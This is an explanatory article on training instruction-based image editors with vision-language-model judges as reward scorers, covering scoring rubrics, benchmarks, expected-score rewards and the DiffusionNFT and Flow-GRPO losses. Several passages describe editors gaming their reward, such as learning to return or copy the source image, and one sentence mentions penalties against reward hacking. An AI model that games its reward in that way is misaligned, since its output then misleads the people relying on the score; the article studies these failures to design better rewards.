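# Vision-language models as reward judges for training image editors, and the effect of rubric weights

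## What is an image editor trained to do, and on what criteria is it judged?

Instruction-based image editing means changing an existing picture according to a written request. A user supplies a source image and an instruction such as "change the car to red", and a generative model, the editor, returns an image in which the car is red and the street, the driver and the light look as they did before. Earlier text-driven methods required a description of the finished picture, and some needed a hand-drawn mask around the area to repaint. The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) contrasts the instruction "Remove the hat" with a description such as "A puppy with a hat and a smile", and names InstructPix2Pix as the first system to learn editing from instructions. In *InstructPix2Pix* (2022), Brooks, Holynski and Efros cite as a key benefit that users no longer have to describe what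 stays the same.

Short instructions also make the result harder to score. The car request is easy, and *UniWorld-V2* (2025) uses it as an example where most attempts succeed. But the request names one change without listing everything that must stay the same, so anyone checking the result has to look at both the car and the rest of the picture.

### How an editor draws a picture

Most current editors are diffusion or flow-matching models, which start from random noise and turn it into an image over several steps. Flow matching is the simpler of the two to write down. Take a finished image x₀ and a sheet of pure noise x₁, and blend them:

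xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

At t = 0 the blend is the picture, and at t = 1 it is noise. The straight path between them has a constant velocity, v = x₁ − x₀. A neural network receives the blend, t and a condition c, and predicts v. Training reduces the average squared error ‖v − v_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖², where v_θ is the network's prediction. To make a new image, the program starts from fresh noise and takes small steps against the predicted velocity until t reaches 0. With a perfect prediction, one step would be enough, but many pictures are possible from pure noise, and the guess with the lowest squared error is their average, which looks blurred. Each step narrows the possibilities and sharpens the guess.

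In an editor, the condition c contains the source image and the instruction. The editor therefore uses the source as a reference while redrawing the whole picture, and it must learn to keep the street as it was. Brooks and colleagues show that different starting noise gives different edits of the same photograph, so one request can produce any number of candidate edits.

### Why before-and-after pairs run short

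The direct way to train an editor is to show it the correct output. For the car, x₀ would be a photograph of the same street at the same moment with the car already red, and the network would learn to reproduce it. Such photographs hardly exist. *Learning an Image Editing Model Without Image Editing Pairs* (Kumari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the substitutes. Video frames provide natural pairs, but they show only the changes that happen in videos, and the two frames almost never line up pixel for pixel. Retouching by hand works but is slow. The remaining option is synthetic pairs, which other models generate.

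To create training data for InstructPix2Pix, Brooks and colleagues wrote 700 examples of a caption, an instruction and a changed caption, fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them, and used it to produce about 454,000 more. The image generator Stable Diffusion then turned each pair of captions into a pair of pictures, with up to 100 attempts per pair, and an automatic filter kept the attempts in which the change in the images matched the change in the captions. The resulting editor inherited Stable Diffusion's difficulty with counting objects and moving them around, and Brooks and colleagues say the visual quality of the generated data also limits the model. Later teams generated more data and discarded more of it. For *Step1X-Edit*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) made over 20 million triplets of source image, instruction and target image, and kept about one million. Better filtering removes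 bad examples, but the remaining ones still contain whatever artefacts the filter misses, and they become outdated as generators improve.

Supervised training has another weakness, which better pairs may not fix. According to the UniWorld team, it tends to make editors ignore complex instructions and reconstruct the input instead. This is plausible given how the loss is calculated. If the car fills a tenth of the frame, a network that copies the source gets the other nine tenths of the target right. InstructPix2Pix offers some support. When Brooks and colleagues trained the editor on less data, it made only subtle or stylistic adjustments and its outputs stayed close to the source.

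### A judge in place of a target

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a target image. The editor generates a group of candidate edits from one source image and instruction, a reward function scores them, and training moves the editor toward the high-scoring candidates and away from the low-scoring ones. The UniWorld team trained on 27,572 samples, each needing only a source image and its instruction. *Trust Your Critic* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,400 samples.

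The scorer is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which reads images and text together and answers in text. This model, called the judge, receives the source image, the edited image, the instruction and a scoring prompt, and one of several methods converts its output into a score. A judge is frozen if its parameters do not change while the editor trains, so its standard and its flaws stay the same throughout training.

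The prompt contains a rubric, which lists the criteria to score and the rules for scoring each one. Training needs a single number per image, the reward, so someone has to decide how to combine the criterion scores. The simplest method is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Suppose the judge gives the red car 4 out of 5 for making the change and 5 out of 5 for leaving the rest alone. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these scores become 0.75 and 1. The reward is 0.875 with weights of 0.5 each, and 0.8 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. For the same image, the editor can therefore gain more reward by improving the car under the second set of weights.

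Reinforcement learning still usually relies on paired data. Kumari and colleagues point out that it depends heavily on a good starting editor, which has typically already been trained on pairs. Their own method avoids pairs by sending the VLM's error signal back through the image into the editor, which uses the judge more directly than a score alone. Their rubric has two yes-or-no questions, one on whether the edit happened and one on whether the rest of the picture was preserved.

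### Execution, consistency and perceptual quality

Zhao and colleagues' editing reward uses two criteria, execution and consistency, each scored from 1 to 5. Execution, which many papers call instruction following, is how accurately the editor carried out the request. Consistency, which other papers call preservation, is how well the edit preserves objects and regions outside the request. The reward leaves out a third criterion, perceptual quality, which is whether the image looks natural and free of artefacts such as smeared faces or impossible shadows.

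Execution and consistency pull against each other because every change puts something else at risk. An editor that repaints the car boldly may also alter its model, the driver's face or the shopfront behind it. A timid editor leaves all of these alone and delivers a car that is faintly pink. At the far end of timidity lies the untouched source, which has perfect consistency and no execution at all, and which also looks entirely natural if the source was a real photograph. (Whether an editor will learn to return it depends on the reward.)

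Brooks and colleagues measured this trade-off before anyone trained editors with VLM judges. They plotted how similar the edited image was to the source against how well the change in the image matched the change in the captions. They called the two "competing metrics" because raising one lowered the other. Their editor has a setting for each, which the user can change when editing, and they found it best to adjust the settings for each image. Fixed reward weights instead set a single balance during training for all requests.

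Consistency is also hard to define, because a correct edit can require changes elsewhere in the image. In one of Brooks and colleagues' examples, adding boats to a lake also adds ripples, and a new skyline is reflected in the water. If an edit turns a car red, its reflection in a puddle should turn red too. A rule that penalized every changed pixel outside the car would give the better edit a lower score, which is a good reason to use a judge that can interpret a scene instead of a pixel comparison.

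People seem to care about what an editor leaves unchanged. Liu and colleagues had 55 participants rank the outputs of four editors. On the requests that every tested system answered, Google's Gemini 2 Flash came first, which they attribute mainly to how well it preserved identity. On the full set of requests, it fell behind OpenAI's GPT-4o and their own Step1X-Edit, so the preference is not uniform.

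### VIEScore

Much of this work builds on the scoring scheme in *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which prompts VLMs to score images without fine-tuning. Ku, Jiang and colleagues intended it to replace human raters, not to provide a training signal. The scheme has remained in use longer than the models they tested, and *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses it to represent popular practice in judging images.

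For an edit, the judge gives four scores from 0 to 10. Two come from comparing the source with the result. One rates the success of the edit, and the other rates over-editing, from 0 for a scene completely different from the original to 10 for a "minimally edited yet effective" version of it. Ku and colleagues call these two scores semantic consistency (SC), although they cover execution as well as consistency in the sense used above. The other two scores, for naturalness and artefacts, make up perceptual quality (PQ). For these the judge receives only the edited image, because including the input images made its scores agree less with human ratings. With GPT-4V as judge, the correlation with human ratings of perceptual quality on text-guided edits was 0.43 without the inputs and 0.23 with them.

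The overall score O takes the lower score within each group and then the geometric mean of the two results:

O = √( min(success, over-editing) × min(naturalness, artefacts) )

Invented scores for three versions of the car picture show how this rule compares with a plain average of the same four numbers.

| Result | Success | Over-editing | Naturalness | Artefacts | O | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
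| Red car, street intact | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | 8.75 |
| Red car, street redrawn | 9 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 4.9 | 7.25 |
| Source returned unchanged | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 7.0 |

With a plain average, the unchanged photograph scores within a quarter of a point of an edit that at least produced a red car. Ku and colleagues' rule gives the unchanged photograph zero, because preserving the original can't make up for a failed edit. A strict reading of the prompt also would not give the copy a 10 on the over-editing criterion, since an unchanged picture is hardly an effective edit. The total is zero with or without that 10, because the rule uses the minimum score.

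### GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit

Most of the published gains from training with a judge are gains on two benchmarks, and in both a VLM does the scoring.

For GEdit-Bench, introduced in the Step1X-Edit paper, Liu and colleagues collected more than a thousand editing requests from Reddit and similar sites. They removed near-duplicates and kept 606, sorted into 11 categories and written in both English and Chinese. Scoring follows VIEScore, with semantic consistency (SC), perceptual quality (PQ) and an overall score, each from 0 to 10. Liu and colleagues describe SC as conformity to the instruction, but in VIEScore it is the lower of two scores, one for editing success and one for over-editing, so a low SC can mean either that the editor did nothing or that it changed too much.

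EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, defines the overall score as the geometric mean of SC and PQ. The published averages fit this definition only if the score is calculated for each image and then averaged. On the English requests, InstructPix2Pix averages 3.30 for SC and 6.19 for PQ. The geometric mean of those averages is 4.52, but the published overall score is 3.22. It is lower because an image with an SC of zero gets an overall score of zero, whatever its PQ. An editor that fails completely on some requests and does well on others will therefore score lower overall than its average SC and PQ suggest.

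*ImgEdit* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training set and a benchmark, both also called ImgEdit. The benchmark's basic suite has 734 test cases over nine kinds of edit, from adding and removing objects to changing a person's pose. GPT-4o rates each result from 1 to 5 for instruction adherence, editing quality and detail preservation. Ye and colleagues cap the last two at the adherence score because they consider following the instruction fundamental to the task. If an editor told to recolor a blue car leaves it blue and gets 1 for adherence, it also gets 1 for detail preservation, even if the rest of the image is perfect. Like VIEScore's minimum, the cap gives an unchanged copy a score at the bottom of the scale, provided the scorer notices that nothing changed.

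Before Zhao and colleagues trained it, the open editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 scored 8.15 for SC, 7.86 for PQ and 7.54 overall on GEdit-Bench, and 4.35 on ImgEdit.

An editor's score depends partly on which model assigns it. In *Step1X-Edit*, the prefix G_ marks scores from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 according to the table captions, though the text says GPT-4o, and Q_ marks scores from the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The choice of scorer can change a weak editor's score considerably. InstructPix2Pix gets 3.22 overall from the GPT scorer and 4.58 from Qwen. Zhao and colleagues use the G_ columns, but they report 3.68 for InstructPix2Pix. On ImgEdit, the UniWorld team replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, and the baseline scores in *Trust Your Critic* match theirs to the second decimal, which suggests that Zhao and colleagues reused them. Differences of a few tenths between papers may therefore reflect the scoring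 as much as the editor, and comparisons within one table are much safer. *GEditBench v2* (2026) is a separate benchmark, so its scores are not comparable with these.

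## How does a vision-language model turn two images and an instruction into a score?

The same VLM can give the same edit different scores depending on how the prompt words the criteria, whether the model writes out its reasoning before scoring, and whether a program takes the score from the model's text or from its output probabilities. The training team makes these choices before training begins.

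### From the prompt to a list of probabilities

An image encoder cuts each image into patches and turns them into vectors, which the judge processes in one sequence with the words of the prompt. In *UniWorld-V2*, the prompt contains the source image, the edited image, the instruction, requirements specific to the type of edit, and a request to rate the result from 0 to 5 "based on the accuracy and quality of the edit". It describes only the ends of the scale. A 0 is for an edit to the wrong object or one that misses the requirements completely, and a 5 is for an edit to the right object that meets the requirements and looks good. The judge combines these qualities into a single number without any explicit weights.

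For each position in its answer, a language model calculates a number called a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. At the position of the score, most of the probability normally falls on digits. For one version of the red car, the judge might assign probabilities of 0.1 to "3", 0.6 to "4" and 0.3 to "5".

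### A written score or an expected score

The simplest approach is to let the judge write its answer and have a short program extract the digit. If the judge always writes its most likely token, this car gets a 4, or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The training method in *UniWorld-V2* is UniWorld Edit-R1 (the prefix matters, because a later and different method shares the name Edit-R1). It uses the probabilities themselves. The program takes the logits for the tokens 0 to 5, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1, and calculates the expected score:

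s = Σ w(r) · p(r), for r = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

Here p(r) is the probability of token r, and w(r) is its numerical value. The score is then normalised to run from 0 to 1:

s̄ = (s − min w) / (max w − min w) = s / 5

For the red car, s = 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.2, and s̄ = 0.84.

The expected score can separate two edits that are close in quality. Suppose the judge assigns a second version of the car probabilities of 0.3 for "3", 0.6 for "4" and 0.1 for "5". Its expected score is 3.8, or 0.76, which is lower than the first version's. The most likely token is 4 for both, so they would tie if the judge used only that token. If the judge instead sampled a token from the probabilities, the first version would win 45% of the time, the two would tie 42% of the time, and the second version would win 13% of the time. Training compares the edits within a group, so a tie between two edits gives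 the editor no training signal favoring the better one.

*TrustJudge* (2025), a study of inconsistency in language-model judges, also notes that taking the most likely score gives the same number for many different distributions, which loses information about their shape. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that, for judges of text, the expected score agreed with human preferences better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs in one benchmark. The expected score picked the better answer in 72% of those ties.

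The UniWorld team ran a similar test on image edits. Five people annotated 800 edits made from 200 combinations of image and instruction. Three of them compared each pair of edits, either choosing the better one or calling them equal, and the team accepted any judgment that at least two shared. If no two agreed, the other two annotators also judged the pair, and the team discarded it if agreement was still below 60%. A scoring method's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it gives the higher reward to the edit that people preferred.

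| How the program gets the score | No reasoning | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Written score | 60.82% | 62.37% |
| Expected score | 74.74% | 63.40% |
| Probability of "Yes" | 67.01% | not reported |

UnifiedReward, a reward model that another group had already trained, reached 65.46%.

The paper does not give the number of pairs, but all six percentages match whole numbers of pairs out of 194, so the test probably had about that many. On 194 pairs, the expected score without reasoning was right 145 times, the probability of "Yes" 130 times and the written score 118 times. Each percentage would then have a margin of error of six or seven points. The expected score's lead is probably real, but the order of the other methods could easily change with a new sample. The written score may also have been at a slight disadvantage, because the appendix describes its scale as 1 to 5 instead of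 0 to 5. The team dropped the pairs that people could not agree on, so the remaining pairs are probably easier to judge than the close calls that come up in training.

### Yes or no, or a finer scale

A yes-or-no question, like the two in Kumari and colleagues' rubric, can also produce a graded reward, because the model's probability of answering "Yes" is a number between 0 and 1. However, this number reflects how likely the edit is to pass, not how good it is, so two edits that clearly pass might get 0.98 and 0.99 even if one is much better.

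A written yes or no is coarser still. *MT-EditFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains editors on chains of instructions and shows how quickly successes become rare if a chain succeeds only when every step does. If each step succeeds with probability p, a group of G candidates with K steps each contains G·pᴷ successful chains on average. With twelve candidates, three steps and a 50% chance of success at each step, that is 1.5 successes, and about one group in five has none. The paper found that this strict rule did not give the editor an effective learning signal. It therefore also averaged the scores of the separate steps, using either yes-or-no answers or a scale from 1 to 5, so that a partly successful chain earns partial credit.

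Finer scales help up to a point. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) widened VIEScore's 0-to-10 range and measured how often the judge's overall score agreed with human preferences between edits. GPT-4.1's agreement rose from 69.1% on the original range to 70.5% with a maximum of 25, then fell to 68.9% with a maximum of 30. On the same three ranges, agreement for EditScore-7B, a judge they fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's scores, rose from 60.5% to 65.9%, then fell to 62.9%. A judge may not use the extra numbers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with text, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often on a 99-point scale (20%) than on a 9-point scale (17%).

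### Why reasoning can hurt

Reasoning before answering took 11 points off the expected score in the UniWorld team's test. This is surprising because language models usually do better on hard problems if they reason first. The team explains the drop by saying that the judge's own text pulls it away from the pictures. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so once the judge has written that the car is now a convincing red, a high score is likely to follow even if half the bonnet is still blue.

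With reasoning, the written score improved slightly, from 118 correct pairs to 121, when it should have worsened if reasoning had drawn the judge's attention away from the images. Wang and colleagues offer a better explanation, based on their finding that reasoning narrowed the distribution of scores in text judges. When GPT-4o scored single answers, the average standard deviation on one benchmark was 0.103 of the scale without reasoning and 0.039 with it. The judge's written conclusion almost determines the digit that follows, so the expected score carries little more information than the written one. The UniWorld team's two results with reasoning are indeed nearly the same, at 62.37% and 63.40%.

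Other results for image judges favour reasoning, at least when the program reads a written score. Luo and colleagues found that reasoning before scoring raised agreement with people from 69.5% to 70.5% for GPT-4.1, from 74.1% to 75.5% for GPT-5, and from 62.1% to 65.9% for EditScore-7B. Huang and colleagues found that thinking moved Qwen3-VL-8B's average score for poor edits closer to 1, the lowest possible score, but also made its scores more variable.

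More variable scores may seem to contradict Wang and colleagues' narrower distributions. Both can be true, because the variance of a score S has two parts:

Var(S) = E[Var(S | T)] + Var(E[S | T])

T is the reasoning text. The first term is the spread in scores that remains once the judge has written a particular text, and the second is the spread between the conclusions of different texts. Reasoning can shrink the first term and enlarge the second. An expected score calculated after a single text then reflects that text's conclusion precisely but leaves out the other conclusions the judge might have reached.

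One remedy is to have the judge write several answers and average their scores. With four answers instead of one, EditScore-7B's agreement with people rose from 65.9% to 72.7%. The judge has to write all four answers for each edit, but it can process the images and prompt just once.

### Describing the difference before grading it

Zhao and colleagues noticed that VLMs often overlook details when grading an edit but can identify the same details when asked to describe them. A judge might give the red car full marks and miss a changed number plate, yet mention the plate if it only has to list the differences between the two photographs. Their "difference-first" procedure therefore separates describing from grading. One prompt collects the obvious differences between the source and the edit, and another covers details such as quantity, shape, texture and position. The answers are combined into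 a report. A VLM then receives both images, the instruction and the report, and scores the edit on execution and consistency.

The prompts for the description include the two images but not the instruction, which may matter as much as the order of the steps. Without the instruction, little would prompt the model to report a red car that isn't in the picture. The description is a record of what changed, while the reasoning in the UniWorld team's test was an argument for a grade. Zhao and colleagues say that the description brought scores significantly closer to expert judgments, but they give no figures for scoring with and without it.

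They use the procedure only to label training data. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter judge on the resulting 370,000 examples, and its scores came closer to human scores than those of the general-purpose model it started from. When this judge scores an editor's output, its prompt contains no difference report, so any benefit from the descriptions has to come through what it learned from the labels. The judge writes brief reasoning and then a score from 1 to 5, with separate prompts for execution and consistency.

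### Checking the reasoning against the image

Averaging several reasoned scores cancels out errors only if the errors differ, but Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation-Verification Reward for Consistent Multi-Reference Image Editing* that the judge tends to repeat the same mistake on difficult images. They study edits that combine several pictures, such as putting a watch from one photograph on a runner in another. On 500 generated samples, a single short rationale from the judge was valid 70% of the time. With five attempts, at least one was valid for 89% of the samples. If the attempts had been independent, that figure would have been 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%.

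Their Evaluation-Verification Reward, published in July 2026, keeps the reasoning but adds a check. It uses five criteria: fidelity to the reference object, fidelity to the scene, harmony between the two, execution, and visual quality. For each one, the judge writes five short rationales, each with a score from 1 to 5. A second VLM, the verifier, receives the images, the instruction and the five evaluations. (In most of the experiments, both are the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B.) The verifier lists the factual claims in the evaluations, checks them against the pictures, and marks each evaluation as valid or invalid. An evaluation is invalid if it relies on an unverified claim, misapplies the rubric, gives a score that does not follow from its observations, or omits a critical flaw. The score for criterion d is the average over the valid evaluations:

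r_d = Σ vᵢSᵢ / (Σ vᵢ + ε)

Sᵢ is the score in evaluation i, vᵢ is 1 if the evaluation is valid and 0 if not, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The reward is the geometric mean of the five criterion scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

In one example, the edited picture shows a runner's watch with its face turned sideways, so the runner could not read it. Methods without verification scored the picture between 4.4 and 5, giving its good lighting and seamless fit as reasons. The verifier rejected the evaluations that missed the problem, and the final score was 3. Miao and colleagues argue that verification works even when the same model evaluates and verifies, because checking a specific claim is easier than making an open-ended assessment. Zhao and colleagues' procedure similarly replaces part of the grading with a narrower question about what is in the image.

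Verification also agreed most closely with human judgments in Miao and colleagues' comparison, with an alignment of 0.707. Alignment was 0.659 for the average of five reasoned scores, 0.643 for expected scores in the style of UniWorld Edit-R1, 0.629 for written scores with reasoning, and 0.578 for written scores without it. A judge that reasoned about all five criteria in one answer had the lowest alignment, 0.473. When Miao and colleagues trained an editor with a joint judgment instead of separate ones, the editor learned to copy the background scene and lost its ability to edit.

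Direct scoring, without verification, also inflated the scores. They averaged 0.95 on the 0-to-1 scale with a variance of 0.029, while verified scores averaged 0.63 with a variance of 0.073. A judge that gives almost every edit a top score can hardly rank them, though a lower average isn't better in itself.

The effect on the trained editor was smaller. When Miao and colleagues scored the results with another model, Qwen3.5-plus, the original editor got 0.56, the editor trained without verification got 0.66, and the editor trained with it got 0.68. Each image needs 25 evaluations and five verification passes, although they say running the judge in parallel with the editor's updates keeps the extra waiting time negligible. If the verifier fails, the method uses the plain average of the five scores, which can bring back the inflated scores.

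The result in the watch example also depended partly on the prompts. The harmony prompt includes an instruction to pay attention to how a person wears an object, and it mentions "screen orientation". The verifier's prompt states that criticisms about wearing patterns and physical laws may be justified. The same procedure might have missed a flaw that the prompts didn't mention.

### How much the wording decides

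Zhao and colleagues print their scoring prompts in full, and these prompts determine much of what the judge rewards before anyone chooses a weight. For execution, a 5 requires every part of the request, a 3 allows one significant requested element to be missing or wrong, and a 1 means no requested change is visible. The judge must consider only "whether the REQUESTED changes are present and correctly implemented", and must ignore "extra/unrequested modifications, rendering quality, realism" and unrelated consistency issues. If the instruction is to make a car red, an edit that does so can therefore get a 5 for execution even if it also redraws the entire street.

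Under the consistency prompt, the model answers the opposite question: "Did any changes occur that were NOT mentioned in the instruction?" It is explicitly instructed to ignore whether the edit succeeded. One significant unintended change gives a 4, two or three give a 3, and four or more give a 2, with similar limits for minor changes. An untouched copy of the source fits the definition of a 5, whereas VIEScore's top mark for over-editing also requires an effective edit.

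The judge is then given a list of changes to overlook. The list includes background that becomes visible when the editor removes an object, and environmental changes that are a "DIRECT PHYSICAL consequence" of the edit, such as wet ground after adding rain. The car's red reflection in a puddle should therefore not lower the score. The judge must also overlook small differences in sharpness, noise, color temperature, lighting and saturation, unless the instruction is about them, so an editor can slightly shift the tint of the whole photograph without losing a point. Rendering quality doesn't count under the execution prompt either, so a slightly blurred picture can score 5 on both criteria.

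Another exclusion depends on the type of instruction. If the user asks to replace an object, any attribute of the new object may differ, but if the user asks to change one attribute, only that attribute may change. Suppose the editor turns a blue hatchback into a red saloon. The new body shape is an inconsistency under "change the car to red" but acceptable under "replace the car with a red one", even though the user may well have meant the same thing by both. A general prompt has to cover such cases for every possible request, which is one reason to write a separate checklist for each instruction.

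Zhao and colleagues also tell the judge in both prompts that the second image is "known to have been altered based on this instruction". This is false if the editor has returned the source unchanged, and it could lead the judge to report a change that isn't there. Luo and colleagues, who adapted their prompt from VIEScore, instead warn the judge that "sometimes the two images might look identical" because the edit failed. Neither paper reports how its wording affects the scores of unchanged images.

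## How does the score change the editor?

Most training methods use the judge's score only to compare edits from the same group, then make the editor more likely to produce edits like the higher-scoring ones. A score of 0.84 doesn't show which pixels to improve. Kumari and colleagues instead backpropagate from the judge's answer through the judge's network, which shows how each part of the picture should change.

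### One training step in UniWorld Edit-R1

UniWorld Edit-R1 uses only the scores. For each source image and instruction, a slightly older copy of the editor generates a group of 12 candidate edits from different starting noise. In the published settings, a round covers 24 groups, or 288 edits. To save time, the editor generates them at 512 × 512 pixels in six denoising steps. The judge then gives each edit an expected score between 0 and 1.

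Next, the program compares each edit with the rest of its group. If sᵢ is the score of edit i, m is the group's average score, and Z is a scaling factor such as a standard deviation, then

rᵢ = ½ + ½ · clip((sᵢ − m) / Z, −1, 1)

The clip function replaces values below −1 with −1 and values above 1 with 1, so r always lies between 0 and 1. An edit with the group's average score gets 0.5.

The loss that uses r comes from Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, who developed it for text-to-image models. They treat r as the probability that a picture belongs in a set of good examples, with the remaining probability assigned to a set of bad ones. The program takes an edit as x₀, blends it with fresh noise x₁ at a random time t, and calculates the velocity v = x₁ − x₀, as in ordinary flow matching. Supervised training would pull the editor's prediction toward v for every picture.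 DiffusionNFT pulls it toward v for good edits and pushes it away for bad ones:

L = r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²

v⁺ = (1 − β) · v_old + β · v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + β) · v_old − β · v_θ

Here v_θ is the velocity that the editor in training predicts, v_old is the older copy's prediction for the same blend, and β is a positive number, with smaller values giving a larger change.

The UniWorld team sets β to 1, which makes the formulas easier to read. v⁺ is then v_θ itself, and v⁻ is 2v_old − v_θ, the mirror image of v_θ on the other side of v_old. For a single edit, the loss is lowest when

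v_θ = v_old + (2r − 1) · (v − v_old)

With r = 1, the best prediction is v, so the editor learns to draw this edit as if it were a target image. With r = 0.5, the best prediction is v_old, and nothing changes. With r = 0, the best prediction is as far from v_old as v is, but in the opposite direction. The network can't fit each edit separately, because different edits can produce similar blends, so it learns an average of these best predictions. Random differences between edits tend to cancel out in the average, but if the good edits all have a fully red bonnet and the bad ones don't, that difference remains.

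The bad examples are essential to training the editor. When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term of the loss, which uses those examples, the rewards collapsed almost instantly. They note that for language models, by contrast, training only on good answers remains a strong baseline.

After each round, the older copy moves part of the way toward the newly trained editor:

θ_old ← η · θ_old + (1 − η) · θ

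where θ stands for the editor's parameters. With η = 0, the new parameters replace the old ones at once. Zheng and colleagues found that this gave fast early progress but made training unstable, while η = 0.9 made it slow. They start with a small η and increase it.

These calculations don't depend on how the judge works internally. Zhao and colleagues use the same loss with their fine-tuned judge and a different reward formula.

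### When every edit scores about 0.96

Dividing by a standard deviation can cause problems. The table shows two invented groups of four edits, where Z is the standard deviation of each group's scores.

| Edit | Mixed group: score | Mixed group: r | Successful group: score | Successful group: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.962 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.961 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.959 | 0.18 |
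| D | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.958 | 0.00 |

In the mixed group, the editor moves toward two good edits and away from two poor ones. The values of r are nearly the same in the successful group, even though its best and worst scores differ by only 0.004. This difference is 0.02 of a point on the judge's scale from 0 to 5, equivalent to moving 2% of the probability from "5" to "4". The judge isn't accurate enough for such a difference to mean much, but the editor would still move away from a good red car as strongly as from a failed edit.

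*UniWorld-V2* discards a group if its average score is above 0.9 and the spread of its scores is below 0.05. The paper calls this spread a variance, but the method's name, "Low-STD Group Filtering", suggests a standard deviation. The difference matters for a group with eleven perfect edits and one that scores 0.3. Its variance is 0.037 and its standard deviation is 0.19, so a limit on the variance would discard the group, including its one useful failure, while a limit on the standard deviation would keep it. Both versions discard the successful group in the table, but they keep a group of almost equally poor edits, where dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies noise just as much.

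How much the filter helps also depends on Z. In the paper's formula, Z can be the standard deviation of all the rewards instead of one group's. If that were 0.25, r in the successful group would range only from 0.496 to 0.504, and the group would barely affect the editor even without a filter. In the UniWorld team's test, filtering raised Qwen-Image-Edit-2509's overall score on GEdit-Bench from 7.74 to 7.76, a gain too small to show that filtering matters much.

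Another approach is to make the scores less noisy. *Edit-R2* (2026), which trains an editor on sequences of three instructions, combines several of the judge's scores for the same edit. It also penalizes the editor for moving too far from its original behavior, to try to prevent reward hacking.

### Flow-GRPO

DiffusionNFT learns from finished pictures, whereas an earlier method, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), learns from the individual denoising steps that produced them. It adapts GRPO, which trains language models by making answers with above-average rewards more probable. A flow-matching model normally has no usable probabilities for its steps, because the starting noise fixes the whole path to the finished picture. Flow-GRPO therefore adds a little fresh noise at every step and adjusts the rest of the step so that the overall distribution of pictures stays the same. Each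 step is then a random draw from a bell curve, so the program can calculate its probability.

Every picture gets an advantage, which is its reward compared with the group's:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

For each step, the program also calculates a ratio ρ, the step's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model drew the picture. Training then maximises the average of

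min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

over all the steps and pictures. If A is positive, making the step more probable increases this quantity until ρ reaches 1 + ε, where ε is a small number. Beyond that there is nothing to gain, so a single lucky picture can't change the model much. All the steps of a picture share the same advantage, including any that made it worse.

Liu and colleagues generated images in 10 steps during training instead of the usual 40, which saved time without lowering the final quality. They also added a penalty (the KL term) for moving away from the original model. Without it, a model trained on a human-preference score lost visual diversity.

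Flow-GRPO has to store every intermediate step in generating a picture and use a sampler that adds noise, whereas DiffusionNFT needs only the finished picture and works with any sampler. In Zheng and colleagues' text-to-image tests, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast. On GenEval, which checks pictures for the requested objects, counts, colors and positions, DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000. The UniWorld team repeated the comparison on an image editor and also got better ImgEdit scores with DiffusionNFT.

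### What UniWorld Edit-R1 gained

The UniWorld team trained three editors, two of which have published scores from before and after training. FLUX.1 Kontext [Dev], from Black Forest Labs, improved from 3.71 to 4.02 on ImgEdit and from 6.00 to 6.74 overall on GEdit-Bench. This put it above the stronger Pro version, which scored 4.00 and 6.56. Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 started higher and gained less, improving from 4.35 to 4.48 on ImgEdit and from 7.54 to 7.76 on GEdit-Bench. The team's own editor, UniWorld-V2, scored 4.49 and 7.83 after training.

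Most of the improvement on GEdit-Bench was in semantic consistency, which rose by 0.76 for FLUX.1 Kontext and by 0.21 for Qwen-Image-Edit, while perceptual quality rose by only 0.11 and 0.01. The largest gains on ImgEdit were often on tasks where the editor had been weak. FLUX.1 Kontext went from 3.09 to 3.91 at removing objects but only from 4.12 to 4.19 at adding them. Qwen-Image-Edit went from 3.39 to 3.90 on edits that combine several operations, but got slightly worse at replacing objects and changing backgrounds.

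The size of the judge accounts for part of the gain. With a judge of 7 billion parameters, Qwen-Image-Edit reached 7.66 on GEdit-Bench, and with one of 32 billion it reached 7.74. (The paper's text gives 7.72 for training without the filter, which matches neither figure.)

### EARL

Reinforcement learning is simpler for an autoregressive editor, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens, the way a language model generates text. The model calculates a probability for every token, so GRPO works without added noise. In *The Promise of RL for Autoregressive Image Editing*, Ahmadi, Awal and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train EARL, an editor based on the 8-billion-parameter model Emu3.

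The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored each edit on VIEScore's four criteria, and the program combined these scores into a reward from 0 to 10. Each step used 16 requests with eight edits per request, and the final run lasted 2,000 steps. Ahmadi and colleagues evaluated the results with a different model, GPT-4o-mini, to reduce the risk of rewarding the judge's particular biases. The average score over six benchmarks rose from 3.88 after supervised training to 4.80 after reinforcement learning. OmniGen, a diffusion-based editor trained on about five times as much data, scored 4.70.

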